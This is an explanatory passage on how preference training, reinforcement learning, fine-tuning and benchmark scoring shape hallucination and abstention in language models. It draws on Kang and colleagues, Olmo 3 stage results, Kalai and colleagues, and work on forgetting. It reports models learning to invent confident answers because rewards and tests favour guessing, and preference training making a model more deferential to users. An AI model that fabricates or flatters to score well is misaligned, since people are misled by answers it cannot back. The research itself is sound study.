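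Preference training uses pairs of answers instead of scores. In a simple version from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A pair that ranks "I don't know" above an invented birthplace teaches the model to abstain, and a pair that ranks them the other way teaches it to invent. Like the SFT loss, the formula has no term for truth.

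### When does guessing pay?

Kang and colleagues, who had shown that finetuned models fall back on a learned guess, repeated their experiments with RL. They gave Llama 2 7B a fifth option on multiple-choice exam questions, which meant declining to answer, and let it reply "I don't know" to general-knowledge questions. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an answer therefore earns on average

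$$2p - 3(1 - p) = 5p - 3$$

In one condition, abstaining scored zero, and answering scored higher on average only if $p$ was above 60 per cent. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and loses 1.75 points on average, so the model should abstain. In the other condition, abstaining lost 3 points. Guessing could then never score lower than abstaining, and a blind guess scored 1.25 points higher on average.

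Both trained models did well on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed more, while the other increasingly abstained. The penalty for a wrong answer was the same in both conditions, so penalizing errors is not enough by itself to discourage guessing. Abstaining also has to lose fewer points than a likely error.

SFT had produced a similar pattern when the targets for unfamiliar questions were "I don't know", which counts against Goldberg's claim that only RL can teach this. The advantage of RL is that developers don't have to decide beforehand which questions the model should decline. They only need to be able to mark its answers, and the rewards then favour answering whenever the model is right often enough.

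### Reward models that also guess

Marking is harder for long answers, which may contain dozens of claims. Kang and colleagues could score biographies and plot summaries with FActScore, which checks each claim against retrieved text, but this was too slow and expensive to use throughout RL. They instead trained a reward model to predict the scores. A reward model is usually a finetuned language model, so it may have to judge claims about subjects its training didn't cover.

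In a test with short answers, the researchers trained reward models to score correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. The reward model learned to give unfamiliar answers high scores, whether or not they were true, if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and low scores if they were all wrong.

A reward model does more harm when its scores are too high than when they are too low. Suppose each true claim in a biography earns 2 points, each false one loses 3, and the model could add an invented detail with a 10 per cent chance of being true. Adding the detail should lose 2.5 points on average, so the model would do better to leave it out. But if the reward model marks such details as true 70 per cent of the time, adding one earns 0.5 points on average, and RL teaches the model to invent more. If the reward model wrongly marks true details as false, RL only teaches the model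 to say less.

Kang and colleagues therefore built what they call a conservative reward model:

1. Finetune a base model to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Have it write answers to a set of prompts.
3. Score the answers with FActScore.
4. Train a reward model on these scores, starting from the same base model.

The reward model and the model that writes the answers start with the same knowledge. When the reward model can't judge a claim, the writing model probably hadn't learned the fact either and often got it wrong, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims lower scores. The researchers compared this reward model with a standard one trained on answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had learned many facts that Llama 2 7B had not, so its answers trained the standard reward model to reward claims it couldn't check. The mismatch in knowledge that causes problems in SFT can also make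 the rewards unreliable.

| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two RL models produced about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. Its answer about *Sam and Friends* described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. That isn't quite right, but it is much closer than the SFT model's story about a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy.

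Caution may not explain all of the improvement. The conservative reward model was trained on Llama 2's own writing, which resembled the answers it later scored, and this alone could have made it more accurate.

### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

Becker and colleagues tracked these changes in a general chat model by running their biography and WildHalu tests on three published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, saved after SFT, after DPO (its preference training) and after RL. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from their published totals and percentages.

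| Test | Last training stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
| | DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| | RL | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |
| WildHalu | SFT | 7 | 6,939 | about 2,000 | 77.9% |
| | DPO | 25 | 7,566 | about 2,300 | 76.6% |
| | RL | 29 | 7,235 | about 2,000 | 78.5% |

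On biographies, the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half. Refusals explain much of the fall but can't explain all of it. If the model had only started refusing some requests, the number of supported claims would have fallen too, but it rose slightly.

The biographies that each model did write contained, on average, about 9 supported and 21 unsupported claims after SFT, 17 and 21 after DPO, and 18 and 17 after RL. The later models presumably wrote about better-known people, which would account for some of the extra supported claims. The DPO model made about as many unsupported claims per biography as the SFT model, so it had become more selective about whom to describe but not more careful in its descriptions. That number fell only after RL. Dividing the gain exactly between refusals and better writing would require comparing biographies of the same people at all three stages.

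The improvement looks even larger on FActScore, which rose from 34.7 to 72.4. But 45.8 of those 72.4 points come from the 229 refusals, which count as correct.

On WildHalu, whose subjects are often better known, the later stages brought almost no improvement. The model made more claims after DPO, both true and false, and after RL it made about as many unsupported claims as it had after SFT. The same base model trained only with SFT on answers from Recall Rewrite did better on this test, with 82.7 per cent of its claims supported.

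Most of the new refusals appeared after DPO, before the model had received any rewards for verifiable answers. DPO also more than doubled Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users, so preference pairs can evidently teach useful caution and unwanted deference at the same time.

### Rewards for convincing answers

If people choose the preferred answers, the model learns to produce answers they like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this bias. A plausible invention can score higher than "I don't know", so training teaches the model to sound sure.

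The paper argues this without measuring the effect, but earlier results make it plausible. Crowd workers rated ChatGPT's imitators highly because these models wrote as confidently as ChatGPT, and InstructGPT made up more content after RL than after SFT alone in tasks such as summarising. Rewarding detail carries a similar risk, because a model that earns a point for each unchecked detail should add as many as it can. With Kang and colleagues' rewards, it should add only details that are more than 60 per cent likely to be true.

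### Do tests encourage models to guess?

Automatic marking can reward guessing too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes errors unavoidable in base models. They also blame the tests used to compare models, which give developers little reason to train these errors away.

The first part rests on a link between writing statements and judging them. One can turn any language model into a judge by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

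$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate on a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If the judge is wrong about 20 per cent of statements on birthdays, and the last two terms are 0.01 each, at least 38 per cent of the model's statements about birthdays must be false.

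Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects a person to a date, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. Under simplified assumptions, a base model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. This holds even if the training data contains no errors and includes examples of "I don't know". This result supports the view that guessing begins in pretraining and carries over into SFT.

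Later training could still teach a model to abstain. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers think models keep guessing because of how tests are scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions, an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

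They suggest telling the model how much an error costs. A question would ask it to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with a penalty for mistakes of

$$\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

points, against 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. Kang and colleagues' rewards follow the same rule. Losing 3 points for an error and gaining 2 for a correct answer is equivalent to a penalty of 1.5, which gives the threshold of 60 per cent.

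### Testing the new scoring

The team tested this idea in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. They then added a check for consistency: the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. One can work out the error rates from the published scores:

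| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank every model lower for using it. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to losing 1 point for an error, the check raised all four scores. When the rule was that errors carried no penalty, the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of two answers and never abstained, and this also helped slightly.

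Stating the rule didn't make the models nearly cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the check. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would have beaten them. New instructions alone therefore won't fix the problem; developers would also have to train models to follow them.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make one remedy look bad, but it doesn't show how much fabrication those scores have caused. Developers can still choose a more cautious model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. That model is slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than OpenAI's o4-mini, but it abstains more and makes far fewer errors, while o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong.

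Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test without stated penalties is closer to ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on the subject, since a wrong weight limit for a lift is more dangerous than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

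### Confident errors

A more basic problem is that a model can abstain only when something indicates that it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But if a model is 95 per cent sure of a wrong answer, a rule to answer only when more than 75 per cent sure won't stop it from giving that answer.

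Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that some errors are of this kind. They wrote 500 questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong choice, and error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for a Gemini model to 36.4 per cent for a DeepSeek model. In a similar question, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk that distance, although the car has to be there. Missing knowledge is a very unlikely explanation for this mistake, since it would mean the models had not learned that a car wash requires a car.

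Hu and colleagues didn't measure how confident the models were, so a well-trained model might still learn to express uncertainty on such questions. But rewarding "I don't know" helps more directly when the model lacks a fact than when it has the fact but fails to use it.

### Does RL forget less than SFT?

RL also seems to preserve more of a model's existing abilities than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare SFT and RL models that were equally good at the new task. The RL models' scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell substantially, most sharply after training on mathematics.

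The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the finetuned one and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over the new task's questions. This divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, which the researchers could study more thoroughly, it explained 96 per cent, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34 to 58 per cent.

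The classifier shows why RL stays closer to the original. It had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and for an even digit, any even label counted as correct. Suppose the original model labels a picture of a 4 as "7" with probability 0.6, "4" with 0.3 and "2" with 0.1. RL can maximise the reward by dropping "7" and keeping the other two in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. SFT on data that happens to label the picture "2" pushes the model towards "2" alone. Both results are correct, but the divergence from the new model to the original, the direction used in the researchers' proof, is 0.92 nats for RL and 2.30 for SFT.

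RL's advantage comes from training the model on its own answers, not from RL as such. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the team calculated the correct labels closest to the original classifier and trained on those. They also tried an RL method that ignores wrong answers, which amounts to sampling answers from the model and finetuning it on the correct ones. On the science questions, this caused about as little forgetting as full RL. Preference training on answers from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

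Most later studies agree on the direction of the effect but complicate the explanation:

- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a model's internal circuits, while SFT learned the new task faster. Divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting.
- *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that RL caused almost no loss in the ability to follow instructions.
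- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found exceptions. SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On one difficult science test outside the training subject, the Qwen SFT model beat the RL models.

Style may be part of the cause. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a very simple mathematical model of classification and shows that learning the style of demonstrations can shift the boundary between meanings, even when every demonstration is correct. RL avoids this because it rewards all correct wordings equally. The proof covers only one-token answers in this simple model, so it offers only a possible mechanism for chat models.

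These studies mostly measure general abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions. Unlike the experiments on factual forgetting, they don't test whether a model still recalls particular facts it knew before training. A model could therefore lose many obscure facts while its benchmark score stays steady.

### Learning from examples without copying them

Developers often have example answers but no way to score new ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, let a model learn from examples while practising on its own answers. The same model serves as student and teacher:

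1. The student reads a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the question together with an example answer, then gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher tends to rephrase the example in the model's usual style instead of repeating it. On a task of choosing software tools, the teacher's answers diverged from the original model's by 0.68 nats, while the answers of a model after SFT diverged by 1.26 nats.

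Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation used a frozen teacher to hold old predictions steady. Here the teacher also supplies the new information. The researchers tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in pretraining:

| Method | Direct questions with every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
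| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be which countries needed international aid that year, with no disaster named. The results suggest that self-distillation helped the model use the new facts more flexibly. In separate tests on new skills, it also preserved general abilities much better than SFT, though some forgetting remained. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar contrast on programming tasks, where SFT on a teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting than training on the model's own answers.

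The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it beat SFT by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with a 14-billion-parameter one, but did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter one. The student sometimes copied the teacher's phrases, starting answers with "Based on the text" when it had no text.

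That small fault suggests a larger risk. The teacher has seen a fact that the student hasn't, which is the mismatch Gao described, so the student could learn the teacher's confidence without learning the fact. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether their model declined to answer questions about disasters it had never read about.

### Fabrication and abstention in recent models

Developers' own reports from 2026 show progress, but not a steady move towards abstention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1 per cent of questions wrongly on a deliberately hard multilingual test and said it was unsure on 55.2 per cent, leaving about a third answered correctly. Its error rate was the lowest among the models compared.

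By contrast, a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, according to its system card. Its net score was slightly lower. A test that counted only correct answers would have recorded this as an improvement, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

Hallucination also varies among other Claude models. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but it found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also calls Opus 5 more prone to hallucination than Claude Fable 5. If a model sounds certain when it is unsure, the problem is what it has learned to say, and better rewards could in principle correct that.

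Scores for a finished model don't show which training stage produced its habits. In open recipes such as Olmo 3's, SFT comes first and determines which answers the model gives RL to reward. Olmo 3 declined so few biography requests after SFT that RL alone would have had few refusals to reward. Preference pairs can include refusals written by people or other models, which may be why most of Olmo 3's caution appeared during preference training.
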